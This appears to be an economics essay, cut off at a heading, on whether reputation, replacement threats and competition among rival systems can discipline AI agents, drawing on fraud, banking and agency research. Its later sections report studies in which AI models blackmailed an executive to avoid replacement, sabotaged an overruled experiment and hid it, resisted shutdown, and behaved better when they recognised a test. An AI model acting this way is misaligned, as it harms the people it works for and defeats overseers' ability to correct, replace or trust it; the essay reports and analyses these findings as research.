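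A higher price solves the problem. At $72 the chain makes $2 on each good drill. If it discounts future money at 10% a year and expects to sell the same number of drills every year, the profit from next year onwards is worth $20 for each drill it sells this year, which equals what it could gain by cheating. The $2 is an agency rent that customers pay to keep the chain honest. If competition removes all profit, it also removes the chain's reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler expect rivals to compete for the $2 by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising. Buyers can then reasonably trust a heavily advertised brand a little more, because its owner has more to lose.

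All this assumes that every buyer learns about the cheating before the next purchase. Klein and Leffler note that the price has to be higher still if word spreads slowly, if new customers who haven't heard keep arriving, or if people forget.

To see how much this matters, suppose a company earns π a year while people trust it and can gain an extra g in any year by cheating. Each year it cheats, there is a chance d that someone finds out, after which it earns nothing. It discounts future money at a rate r, so the profits it puts at risk, from next year onwards, are worth π/r today. Cheating for a year brings in g and costs d × π/r on average. Honesty pays when

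g ≤ πd/r.

A company that finds cheating worthwhile this year will keep cheating until it is caught, because it faces the same choice every year.

If π is $10 million and r is 10%, customers' trust is worth $100 million. With a 50% chance of discovery each year, the company won't cheat for a gain of less than $50 million. If the chance is 2%, it will cheat for any gain over $2 million. At a 2% chance, the chain would need a profit of $100 on each drill to stay honest, and few people would pay $170 for a drill that costs $70 to supply.

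### Goods that buyers can't judge even after using them

A buyer can tell that a drill is shoddy the first time they use it on a brick wall, but the quality of some goods is hard to judge even after use. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence goods. A driver whose mechanic has replaced the gearbox can tell that the car runs, but not whether a $50 seal would have fixed it. Similarly, a hardware chain may sell a door that is supposed to hold back a fire for an hour. Few of its customers will ever have a fire, and those who do will rarely be able to tell whether a better door would have held for longer.

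The chance of discovery is then close to zero, and repeat business does little to help. The driver with the unnecessary gearbox is pleased with his car, recommends the mechanic to his neighbours and goes back to him next time. Customers reward the mechanic because they can see that the car runs, and he can achieve that honestly or dishonestly.

People already give AI agents work of this type, such as reviewing a lease before they sign it. They usually do so because they couldn't review it well themselves. If no dispute arises, they won't learn whether the agent understood an awkward clause or skipped it. A reputation score based on past results would count the review as a success either way.

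A company's accounts are like a credence good for its shareholders, because hardly any of them can check the figures. They rely on an auditor, whom the company pays.

### How much fraud never comes to light

Researchers can't count undiscovered frauds, but the fall of the auditor Arthur Andersen gave them a way to estimate the number. Andersen audited about a fifth of all large listed American companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounts turned out to be false. After Enron failed in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems before signing the accounts. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

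*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that started before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Auditors helped to expose frauds at about 2% of the former Andersen clients and 0.6% of the others. If both groups cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed all their frauds, then ordinary scrutiny finds only about 29% of frauds. The same calculation for companies that had to correct their accounts gives 34%. The paper's best estimate, which combines the two, is that a third of frauds come to light, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%.

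In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. If a third of such frauds come out, about 10% of large companies were committing one. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of American listed companies each year, which was $830 billion in 2021.

The method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden if Andersen's clients had cheated more than other companies, but the study found no sign that they had. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct, the clients looked no worse than other companies before the scandal. From 2004 to 2006, when attention had moved on, the two groups were again about equally likely to be caught. The method also assumes that new auditors and journalists caught every fraud. They surely missed some, so ordinary scrutiny probably finds less than a third.

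The 10% estimate is less certain than the finding that much fraud stays hidden. The auditor measure is based on 21 frauds, about seven of them at former Andersen clients. The shareholder lawsuits behind the 3.4% figure had a detection rate of 47%, which would put the share of companies committing fraud at about 7%. The frauds in those lawsuits are also only alleged, because the companies settled before a verdict.

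A one-in-three chance of discovery over the roughly two years the study covers is about 18% a year. At that rate, the company with $10 million of annual profit would resist temptations up to about $18 million.

### What discovery costs

Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) covers all 585 companies that American authorities charged with misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. The companies paid an average of $23.5 million in fines and settlements. They lost much more in the stock market, where their value fell by an average of 38% when the news came out.

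Suppose the hardware chain is worth $70 million and its managers falsify the accounts, which raises its market value to $80 million. On Karpoff and colleagues' averages, discovery would remove the false $10 million and another $30.8 million, leaving the chain worth $39.2 million. About $3.6 million of the extra loss would be legal penalties. The other $27.1 million would come from lost reputation, because lenders, suppliers and customers expect worse behaviour from a company that has lied and offer it worse terms. The reputational loss was larger at companies that depend more on trust than on written contracts, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. However, Karpoff and colleagues calculate this loss by subtracting the false value and the legal penalties from the total, so it includes anything else investors learned from the news, such as that the managers were incompetent.

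So once a fraud is known, markets punish it more severely than the courts do. Karpoff and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the chance of getting caught. Enforcement cases equalled about 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts, or about 80% if half the restatements were innocent. But a company that restates its accounts has already revealed the problem, so this comparison leaves out undiscovered frauds. Dyck and colleagues' lower estimate is a better guide to a dishonest manager's chance of getting caught.

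The punishment is also smaller than the simple condition assumes. Beyond the correction of the false price, the average company lost about 29% of its market value, not all of it. With an 18% chance of discovery, this cuts the largest temptation the company would resist from $18 million to about $5 million. The true figure may well be higher, because Karpoff and colleagues counted only the price falls on certain days and about a third of the companies went bankrupt. But the shareholders lose this money, and some of them bought at the false price. A manager who has sold his shares and left may lose very little.

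### Pressure that leads managers to hide more

Lel and Miller found that boards became more likely to dismiss badly performing chief executives after countries made takeovers easier. A chief executive who expects this can respond by running the company better or by making its results look better. For example, the hardware chain's accountant might record timber that builders have ordered for January as sold in December. Choosing accounting methods to flatter or smooth results is called earnings management, which is sometimes legal and sometimes fraud.

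*Takeover Threats, Job Security Concerns, and Earnings Management* (Sul, 2017) compares companies in 13 countries that passed laws encouraging takeovers between 1995 and 2004 with companies in 20 countries that didn't. Where the laws passed, companies reported suspiciously smooth profits more often, and more of them reported a small profit rather than a small loss. Analysts' earnings forecasts also became less accurate. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Sul puts the increase in earnings management and opacity at 7 to 8% for the median company.

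The increase was larger at companies that were doing badly and where the chief executive was already likely to lose his job. Companies that were more likely to receive a takeover bid did not manage their earnings more than others. Sul concludes that managers feared their own boards rather than bidders. If so, the stronger board oversight that Lel and Miller found also gave managers a reason to manage earnings, because boards judge them partly by figures that the managers produce.

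*How M&A Laws Affect the Risk of Stock Price Crashes* summarises a study by Balasingham Balachandran, Huu Nhan Duong, Hoang Luong and Lily Nguyen that found the opposite. They examined the same kind of law in 12 countries between 1995 and 2002. Managers usually can't hide bad news forever, and when it all comes out at once the share price crashes. The risk of such a crash fell by 16% on average after the laws, and earnings management fell too.

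In countries that protect investors poorly, Sul found the largest increase in earnings management, while Balachandran and his co-authors found the largest fall in crash risk. These results point in opposite directions. The two studies differ by only one in the number of countries that passed laws, so the disagreement probably comes from how they measured earnings management or chose the companies for comparison. Both also compare countries that passed laws in different years, a method that Baker, Larcker and Wang showed can reverse the sign of a result. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the threat of a takeover makes accounts more or less honest on average. Sul's finding about managers who already feared for their jobs is a plausible warning about who is most likely to respond to that threat by hiding things.

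### When the share price is too high

Takeovers and activist campaigns usually target companies whose shares look cheap. A successful fraud inflates the share price, so bidders tend to look at other companies.

Jensen (2004), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, argues that overpriced shares can lead managers to deceive investors. If investors value the hardware chain at $210 million when it is worth $70 million, its managers can't earn enough profit to justify the price except by luck. If they admitted this, the price would collapse, and the board would probably look for someone more optimistic. So they try to appear to be growing by buying other companies with the overpriced shares and starting risky projects that investors like. When these disappoint, they manipulate the accounts. Counting next year's sales early leaves a bigger gap to fill next year, which makes the deception hard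 to stop.

In this situation the usual checks don't work. A team that could make the chain worth $100 million would have to pay at least $210 million for it, so no bidder would make an offer, and an activist who bought a stake would lose money even if his campaign succeeded. Pay in shares makes things worse, because managers gain by keeping the price up. Jensen, who has spent much of his career on how incentives can align managers with shareholders, writes that he has no satisfactory solution to this problem. He thinks boards are responsible for not letting the price get too high in the first place.

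In support, Jensen cites research by Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz on acquisitions. Between 1998 and 2001, buyers' shares lost $240 billion in the three days around deal announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. Most of the losses came from 87 very large deals, whose buyers had unusually highly valued shares and paid mostly in shares. This fits Jensen's account but, as he acknowledges, doesn't show that the same companies' earlier acquisitions were attempts to mislead investors, since some may have created real value.

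A survey Jensen cites suggests that many managers make smaller compromises of this sort. About 80% of 401 finance chiefs said their companies would put off spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than 55% said they would delay a new project, even if this slightly reduced value.

### Enron and Wirecard

Enron's shares peaked at about $90 in August 2000. Jensen guesses that the company was then worth about $30 billion, although the stock market valued it at $70 billion. In September a *Wall Street Journal* reporter pointed out that energy traders' profits depended heavily on their own estimates of what long-term contracts would earn. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* whether Enron's shares were overpriced. The shares fell to about $34 by mid-October, so investors were becoming doubtful, though shares in many other companies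 were falling too. Most analysts still recommended buying Enron, and the credit-rating agencies still rated its debt a safe investment.

On 16 October Enron announced a loss of $618 million for the quarter, and on 22 October it acknowledged that the SEC was asking questions. A smaller rival, Dynegy, agreed to buy the company on 9 November. Dynegy withdrew on 28 November, after learning more about Enron's debts and after the rating agencies had downgraded Enron, which filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. The market for corporate control produced a bidder only after Enron had admitted much of the problem.

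The warnings about Wirecard, a German card-payment processor, started earlier and had less effect. The *Financial Times* began questioning its accounts in 2015, and in February 2016 short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, published accusations of money laundering. The shares recovered and rose for more than two years. In September 2018 Wirecard replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies, so funds tracking the index had to buy its shares.

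In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported allegations of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office. The German regulator BaFin responded by banning new bets against the shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. That April the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest €900 million. In April 2020 KPMG could not confirm a large part of Wirecard's reported profits in a special audit. On 18 June Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because €1.9 billion of cash was missing, and a week later the company filed for insolvency. The shares fell from over €100 to under €4.

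Customers did not help expose the misconduct in either case. Shops that used Wirecard received their money, and the false profits supposedly came from partner companies in Asia, which the shops had no reason to know about. The companies were deceiving investors, and investors who suspected it had trouble convincing the others. Each company had a public explanation for every accusation and an auditor's approval, and its rising reported profits seemed to support both.

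### Banks and the depositors who needn't watch them

In banking, the government deliberately removes some of outsiders' reasons to pay attention. Suppose a bank has $95 million of deposits and $5 million of its owners' money. It can make safe loans that will pay back $104 million, or risky loans that are equally likely to pay back $120 million or $80 million. The risky loans pay back less on average, $100 million, but the owners prefer them. Leaving aside interest on the deposits, the owners keep $9 million from the safe loans. From the risky loans they keep $25 million half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $12.5 million.

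Depositors who knew about the risky loans and could lose money would demand compensation. They would get back only $80 million if the loans failed, so they would need $110 million if the loans succeeded to break even. That would leave the owners with $10 million half the time, or $5 million on average, so they would choose the safe loans. With deposit insurance, the depositors get their $95 million either way and have no reason to ask what the bank is doing. The owners choose the risky loans, and the insurer pays out $15 million each time they fail.

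The United States introduced deposit insurance in 1934 after a wave of bank runs. A run can destroy a sound bank, because the bank can't turn all its loans into cash at once and the last people in the queue may get nothing. Insurance weakens market discipline, but governments accept this to reduce runs, and they try to make up for it with supervisors and rules on how much of their own money owners must put in. Basel II, an international agreement on bank rules from 2004, also required banks to publish more about their risks, in the hope that uninsured investors would use the information.

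Deposit insurance now covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each American bank, which gives larger depositors a reason to be careful, but they may expect the government to rescue them too. Over 90% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, were above the limit. Its accounts had shown large unrealised losses on its bonds for months, but most depositors stayed until March 2023, when they tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Two days after regulators closed the bank, the government announced that it would protect every deposit in full, so even large depositors who hadn't been watching the bank lost nothing.

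Expectations of a rescue also affect professional investors. Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu (1996) studied the interest rates on banks' subordinated bonds, whose holders are among the last to be repaid if a bank fails. In the mid-1980s, after the government had protected all the creditors of the failing bank Continental Illinois, riskier banks did not pay noticeably higher rates on these bonds. By the end of the decade, the government had begun to let bondholders take losses, and riskier banks paid higher rates.

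## Would the prospect of being replaced by a rival system discipline an AI agent?

A firm can test an AI agent against its rivals on the same decisions, whereas a board can't rerun last year under a different chief executive to see whether the first one was to blame for the results. The hardware chain could give the same fifty purchasing decisions to three competing agents, compare their choices, and move the work to the best one that afternoon. It could then run copies of that agent in every shop, while training a good human buyer takes years.

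These conditions seem ideal for competition. Biais and Landier (2013) note in *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* that a principal who could hold an auction among otherwise identical agents could pick the one that needs the smallest rent. With enough bidders, one might expect the rent to disappear.

### Why competition doesn't remove the rent

Suppose the chain hires an outside buyer to choose a supplier for a new range of power tools. If he checks the suppliers carefully, the range has an 80% chance of selling well. If he picks a supplier from a catalogue, the chance is 60%. Checking costs him $10,000 in time and travel. The chain sees only whether the tools sell, so it can pay him for success but not for checking. The buyer has no savings, so the chain can't fine him for failure.

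Let t be his payment if the tools sell well. He takes care only if

0.8t − $10,000 ≥ 0.6t,

so t must be at least $50,000. On average he then receives $40,000 for work that costs him $10,000, and the other $30,000 is his agency rent. The rent grows as care makes less visible difference to the result. If careless work succeeded 70% of the time, the chain would have to pay $100,000 for success, and the rent would be $70,000.

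Now an equally able buyer offers to do the job for $40,000. He would make $22,000 on average if he checked the suppliers and $24,000 if he didn't, so he won't check them. If a successful range is worth $300,000 to the chain, it is left with $200,000 on average if it hires the first buyer and $156,000 if it hires the cheaper one. The chain should therefore turn down the lower bid, so the rent remains however many buyers apply.

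Competition could remove the rent if the buyers could pay up front. A buyer with money could offer the chain $30,000 for the job and would still take care, because he would get $50,000 only if the tools sold. Economists call such a payment a bond. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* treats bonds as the most important theoretical objection to the claim that employers must pay extra to prevent shirking, but notes that explicit up-front bonds are quite rare.

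An AI agent has no savings, but its provider does, so the provider could agree to receive $20,000 if the tools sell and to pay the chain $30,000 if they don't. The difference is still $50,000, and a provider that spends $10,000 on care would just break even. This gives the provider a reason to build a careful agent, but it doesn't change the agent's incentives on the job unless the provider's training makes the agent careful.

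Ongoing employment raises the same problem. In Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, employers catch some shirkers and dismiss them. Dismissal deters shirking only if it costs the worker something. Unemployed people would gladly work for less than the going wage, but employers don't hire them, because they can't credibly promise to work hard at that wage. Leaving aside unemployment benefit, the wage has to exceed the cost of effort by at least

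(e/q) × (b/u + r),

where e is the yearly cost of effort, q the rate at which employers catch shirkers, b the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, u the unemployment rate and r the interest rate. If effort costs $10,000 a year, q is 0.5, and b and r are both 10%, the premium is $42,000 with 5% unemployment and $102,000 with 2%. At full employment no wage is high enough, since a dismissed worker walks straight into another job.

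A widely used AI model is much like a worker at full employment. If one firm drops it, copies go on working for thousands of others. Dismissal carries no stigma in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, because all workers are identical and a new employer learns nothing bad about a worker who was fired. A shared record of AI agents' misconduct could attach a stigma to their dismissal, if renaming an agent didn't clear its record.

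### When more bidders make things worse

In *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard*, Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree (2021) consider firms that compete for a project and then decide how hard to work on it. Careful work costs some firms more than others, and only the firm itself knows its cost. A high-cost firm can claim to be a low-cost one, win the project, and skimp on the work.

Suppose half of all firms are cheap, and the customer always chooses a firm that claims to be cheap if there is one. With two bidders, an expensive firm has a 25% chance of winning if it tells the truth and a 75% chance if it lies. With five bidders, the chances are about 1% and 39%. The customer must therefore leave more money to honest expensive firms to make honesty worthwhile, and the extra money can eventually exceed what the customer saves by having more bidders. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude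 that customers sometimes do better by limiting the number of bidders, or by giving the project to a less efficient firm some of the time.

Some practical evidence suggests that competition for contracts can lower quality. After Medicare, the American health programme for older people, experimented with competitive bidding, the distribution of diabetic supplies got worse. A British newspaper reported that companies bid low for elderly-care contracts and then cut quality. These cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. A firm that gives each task to the cheapest AI agent that passes an entry test is running a similar auction, and a provider could win it with an agent that does fewer checks once it has the work.

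Older AI systems may not provide much competition for newer ones. In Biais and Landier's model, experienced managers who earn low rents are imperfect substitutes for young ones, so the young can choose more opaque and complex technologies than their predecessors and earn larger rents. Similarly, an older AI system that a firm understands well can restrain a newer, more opaque one only on work that both can do.

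All these models assume that the principal knows what the agent might do wrong. The chain's buyer, for example, can only choose from a catalogue. The rents in such models are usually modest, and the economist Robin Hanson takes the literature on agency as strong evidence that AI agents' rents will not be enormous. But the more alarming forecasts concern agents that find harmful actions their principals never thought of, and a model that leaves those actions out can't show how likely they are.

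### What would it mean for a model to mind?

The prospect of replacement can deter an AI agent only if it changes the agent's decisions, which it could do even if the agent has no feelings. An agent told to increase a retail chain's sales of power tools can't do so after the chain switches it off, so a plan that keeps it running may serve that goal better.

An AI agent that wants to avoid being replaced, like a manager who fears a takeover bid, can stay in place either by doing good work or by interfering with its overseers' ability to replace it. The desire that makes the threat of replacement effective also gives the agent a reason to resist, so the threat leads to good behaviour only if that is the easier way to avoid replacement.

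In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment*, which describes experiments on 16 models from several developers, each working as an email agent at a fictional company. In some versions, the agent learned from emails that a new model would replace it later that day. In some, the company's plans conflicted with the goal set in the agent's instructions. The researchers also planted information that the agent could use to harm the company or pressure an executive.

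No model acted against the company when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Either one alone led some models to misbehave, and the threat did so even when the emails described the new model simply as a better performer with the same priorities. When both were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive most often, in 96% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick never did in the original test, but it did in 12% of runs after a small change to the prompt. Telling the models not to do such things often failed to stop them.

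These results don't show that the prospect of replacement makes agents behave worse in general, because the company had already decided to replace the agent for reasons unrelated to anything it had done wrong, and good work could not have saved it. A manager who is certain to lose his job tomorrow has no reason to fear dismissal either. To test deterrence, researchers would tell the agent that the company replaces agents it catches cutting corners, give it a long series of tasks, and measure whether it cuts fewer corners.

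### Objections to the tests

The researchers deliberately made misconduct the only way for the agent to protect its goal. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above him was reachable. Anthropic says models generally preferred ethical options when they had any, and that it had seen no case of this behaviour in real use. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the researcher Aengus Lynch said he went through hundreds of prompts and had to make the scenarios increasingly detailed before models resorted to blackmail.

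Another objection is that the models were continuing a story. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, largely accept this for Anthropic's own models. They think safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and didn't prepare the models for work with tools, so a model faced with the scenario fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

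The Next Web (2026) replies that the harm is the same whether or not the AI was playing a part. That is true for the victim. But if the AI was imitating stories, its behaviour is weak evidence that models treat replacement as a loss, which deterrence requires. Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. This is some evidence against the story explanation, though what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

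Later training has stopped Anthropic's models from resorting to blackmail, at least on this test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has done so. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up similar temptations cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's values cut it to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma were just as effective with a small fraction of the text.

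A model that no longer reacts to the prospect of its own replacement won't resist it, but it also won't behave better to avoid it. Developers are probably right to put preventing resistance ahead of deterrence, since the benefit of deterrence is unproven and an agent that resists replacement could do serious damage.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new scenarios rather than repeating the replacement test. In one scenario, managers at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Many of the other eleven models interfered openly, but only one hid an unauthorised action, in a single run. The researchers also found similar sabotage by an agent facing shutdown.

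Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios to particular models until they found failures, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The rates suggest that training which removes one form of resistance may leave others.

Managers who fear replacement usually protect themselves more slowly and less visibly than by blackmail. Shleifer and Vishny's chief executive, for example, bought a business that only he could run well. A deployer that finds a blackmail message has a good reason to remove the agent at once, but an agent that organised the chain's purchasing around its own methods would be much harder to catch. The 2025 tests compressed the whole conflict into one day, so they could not have detected that kind of entrenchment.

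### Choosing between systems that may recognise a test

Even if the prospect of replacement doesn't change how any agent behaves, the chain can still benefit from choosing the better agent, provided it can tell which one that is. Side-by-side trials are less informative if agents behave differently when they recognise a trial. Suppose agent A breaks the chain's purchasing rules in 2% of cases, both in trials and in real use. Agent B normally breaks them in 10% of cases, but never when it recognises a trial, and it recognises nine trials out of ten. B therefore breaks the rules in only 1% of trial cases. The chain picks B, which breaks the rules five times as often as A in real use. More trials of the same kind would make the chain more confident in the wrong choice.

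There is some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic told Claude to judge whether it was in a test before acting, and Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was. In the scenario with the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs (Lynch et al.). It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so in this case recognising the test didn't make it behave better. The sample is too small to settle much, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

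Developers can also train a model on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations very different from the training scenarios. A customer comparing published scores would have seen a nearly perfect result. A manager can also learn which figures his board looks at, but he can't practise thousands of times for its next review.

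The chain could avoid the problem by relying on records of real orders instead of trials, but it would then learn about the misconduct only after losing money to it. Records also help little with credence goods, whose quality the chain can't judge even after buying them.

### When the rival makes the same mistakes

Even a reliable trial is of little use if all the candidates have the same fault. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, checking whether two models that got the same question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

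| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did models with the same underlying design on the first leaderboard, where the researchers had that information. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and designs. This makes it less likely that competition among the best systems will give a customer independent alternatives.

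A firm that uses one model to check another has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If the chain asks a rival's model to audit its purchasing agent, the audit will tend to miss the mistakes they share.

They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so shared errors explain only part of the difference. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of other employers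 suggests.

The leaderboard figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often a new model fails where the old one failed. If the new model correctly answers most of the questions the old one got wrong, switching is worthwhile even if both give the same wrong answers to the rest. Mistakes on exam questions may also follow a different pattern from misconduct.

Rival systems seem to differ enough for selection to help against some kinds of misconduct, though the evidence is mixed. Blackmail rates in the 2025 tests ranged from zero to 96% across models, and one model accounted for 11 of the 12 covert interventions in the 2026 experiment scenario. Part of this variation may come from tailoring the scenarios to particular models. Lynch was also surprised to find that prompts developed on Claude produced blackmail in other companies' models, which suggests a shared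 weakness.

### What it costs to change agents

Replacing an agent that has run the chain's purchasing for eighteen months takes much longer than swapping one chatbot for another, which can take minutes. The old agent has stored notes on which suppliers deliver late and which accept returns. It has permission to place orders of up to $20,000 without asking, and connections to the stock system, the accounts and the suppliers' websites. Staff have learned how to word their requests to it.

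Suppose that moving the notes, rebuilding the connections, checking the new agent's security and putting up with its early mistakes would cost $45,000, and that the chain expects to keep the new agent for three years. Switching pays only if the old agent's faults cost over $15,000 a year more than the new one's. A smaller difference would not justify replacing the old agent, just as the premium in a takeover bid protects managers whose faults cost less than the premium. The $15,000 limit rises as the notes accumulate, because moving them costs more.

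Permissions also make the incumbent hard to replace, even if the chain has the money to switch. The chain will start a new agent with small orders and close supervision, and it can't see how that agent handles large orders until it allows some. The incumbent keeps its advantage partly because the chain has already taken the risk of letting it place large orders. After a switch, the chain also has to find and cancel every password and scheduled task that the old agent used.

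The chain can keep these costs down by storing the agent's notes in its own files, in a format other systems can read, and by giving a second agent a tenth of the orders from the start. The second agent costs money every month, much as an audit does, but it gives the chain a record of real work to compare. Without such preparation, the cheapest replacement will usually be a newer model from the same provider, which can take over the old one's notes and connections with little extra work but is also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

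## What do economic models say about competition among misaligned AI systems?

A firm with no well-behaved AI system to switch to may still gain from choosing among badly behaved ones, as long as they misbehave in different directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition among misaligned systems can then serve a user about as well as one aligned system would.

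### When biases cancel

In one example, a doctor asks AI models how to treat a patient. Drug companies make or sponsor the models, so each model's objective includes the patient's welfare but also favours one company's drug.

Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient, drug B 0.5 and drug C 0.4. The models can work out these values from her records, but the doctor can't. Each company values its own drug at 0.3 more than it is worth to the patient, because it earns money on the sale, and each rival drug at 0.15 less.

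| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the patient | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Value to company A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Value to company B | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Value to company C | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Average of the three companies | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The companies' biases cancel out in the average, which matches the patient's own values. Suppose doctors end up prescribing drug B to patients like her. Any of the companies could release a completely honest model, and the doctor would then prescribe drug A. Company A would gain 0.55 and company B would lose 0.35. Company C would gain 0.10, because it sells nothing either way and prefers that the patient do well. These changes average 0.10, which equals the patient's gain.

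The average change for the companies always equals the change for the patient, so whenever honesty would help her, at least one company profits from it. In an equilibrium, no company can gain by changing only its own model, so patients do as well as they can.

The general condition is that, for every action the user might take and every state of the world,

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε.

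Here u is the value of the outcome to the user on a scale from 0 to 1, and U₁ to U_k are its values to the k providers. The weights w are nonnegative and sum to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. In the medical example, each weight is one third, and c and ε are zero. Nobody has to know the weights, because they only describe how the providers' interests relate to the user's.

### What the theorems guarantee and assume

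Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned model could always lead the user to her best action, then in every equilibrium among misaligned providers she loses at most 2ε compared with using such a model.

Another theorem covers a user who honestly tells the models how good she thinks each option is, and at the end usually picks the one that looks best. She still does nearly as well as possible if her information and the models' information overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. The guarantee is a little weaker, to allow for misunderstandings and imperfect choices.

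The most practical theorem covers a firm that evaluates all the models, contracts for the best one and uses only that. The firm also loses at most 2ε compared with using an aligned model, and this bound requires no assumption about overlapping information.

All three results assume that providers commit to how their models will behave, roughly as they do when they release a model with fixed weights. Collina and colleagues expect this assumption to become less realistic as agents remember more and change over time. The results also assume that the user knows or can find out how each model behaves, and draws the right conclusions from its answers. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a trial violates this second assumption.

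The providers care about what the user does, not whether she uses their model. Company A gains when the doctor prescribes drug A, whoever recommended it. The pressure on providers in these theorems is therefore not the fear of losing subscribers.

The providers must also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show why with the example of a judge who wants the right verdict and hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and both lawyers know whether this one is. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, but their aims add up to the judge's.

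Suppose each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist. The prosecutor calls everyone guilty, since a judge who learns nothing will convict. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the most he can include before the judge stops believing him. The judge hears both lawyers and gets a third of her verdicts wrong, as many as if she had convicted everyone without listening. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would gain by exposing the guilty defendants whom the defence lawyer called innocent.

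### A bias that every company shares

Suppose instead that the doctor already knows drug A is the best of the three, and can learn from the models only whether a patient needs a drug at all. Most patients do, so a doctor who hears nothing from the models prescribes drug A. For a few patients, taking no drug is worth 0.7, while drug A is still worth 0.6.

No company earns anything from a patient who takes no drug, so all three subtract 0.3 from the value of that option, leaving 0.4. Drug A is worth 0.90 to its maker and 0.45 to each of the others, so all three would rather the doctor prescribed it, and none gains by telling her the truth. If they all keep quiet, these patients get 0.6 instead of 0.7.

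No choice of weights fixes this, because every company ranks drug A above no drug, so any weighted average of their values does too. With equal weights and the best constant, ε is 0.15, so the theorems guarantee only that patients lose no more than 0.3 on average, and the actual loss is well below that.

AI providers probably share some biases of this kind. For example, they all earn more when people rely on AI more, so competition would not cancel a tendency for their systems to recommend using AI more.

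Collina and colleagues also consider providers who honestly try to build aligned models but make random errors. If the errors are independent and right on average, they tend to cancel as the number of models grows. The number that guarantees an error below ε with probability 1 − δ is

k > ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²).

With four treatment options and ten kinds of patient, 369 models are needed to be 95% sure of an error below 0.1. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but there are nowhere near that many independent providers of leading models. Competing models also share many of their mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, and averaging over more models doesn't remove a shared mistake.

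### Tests of the condition

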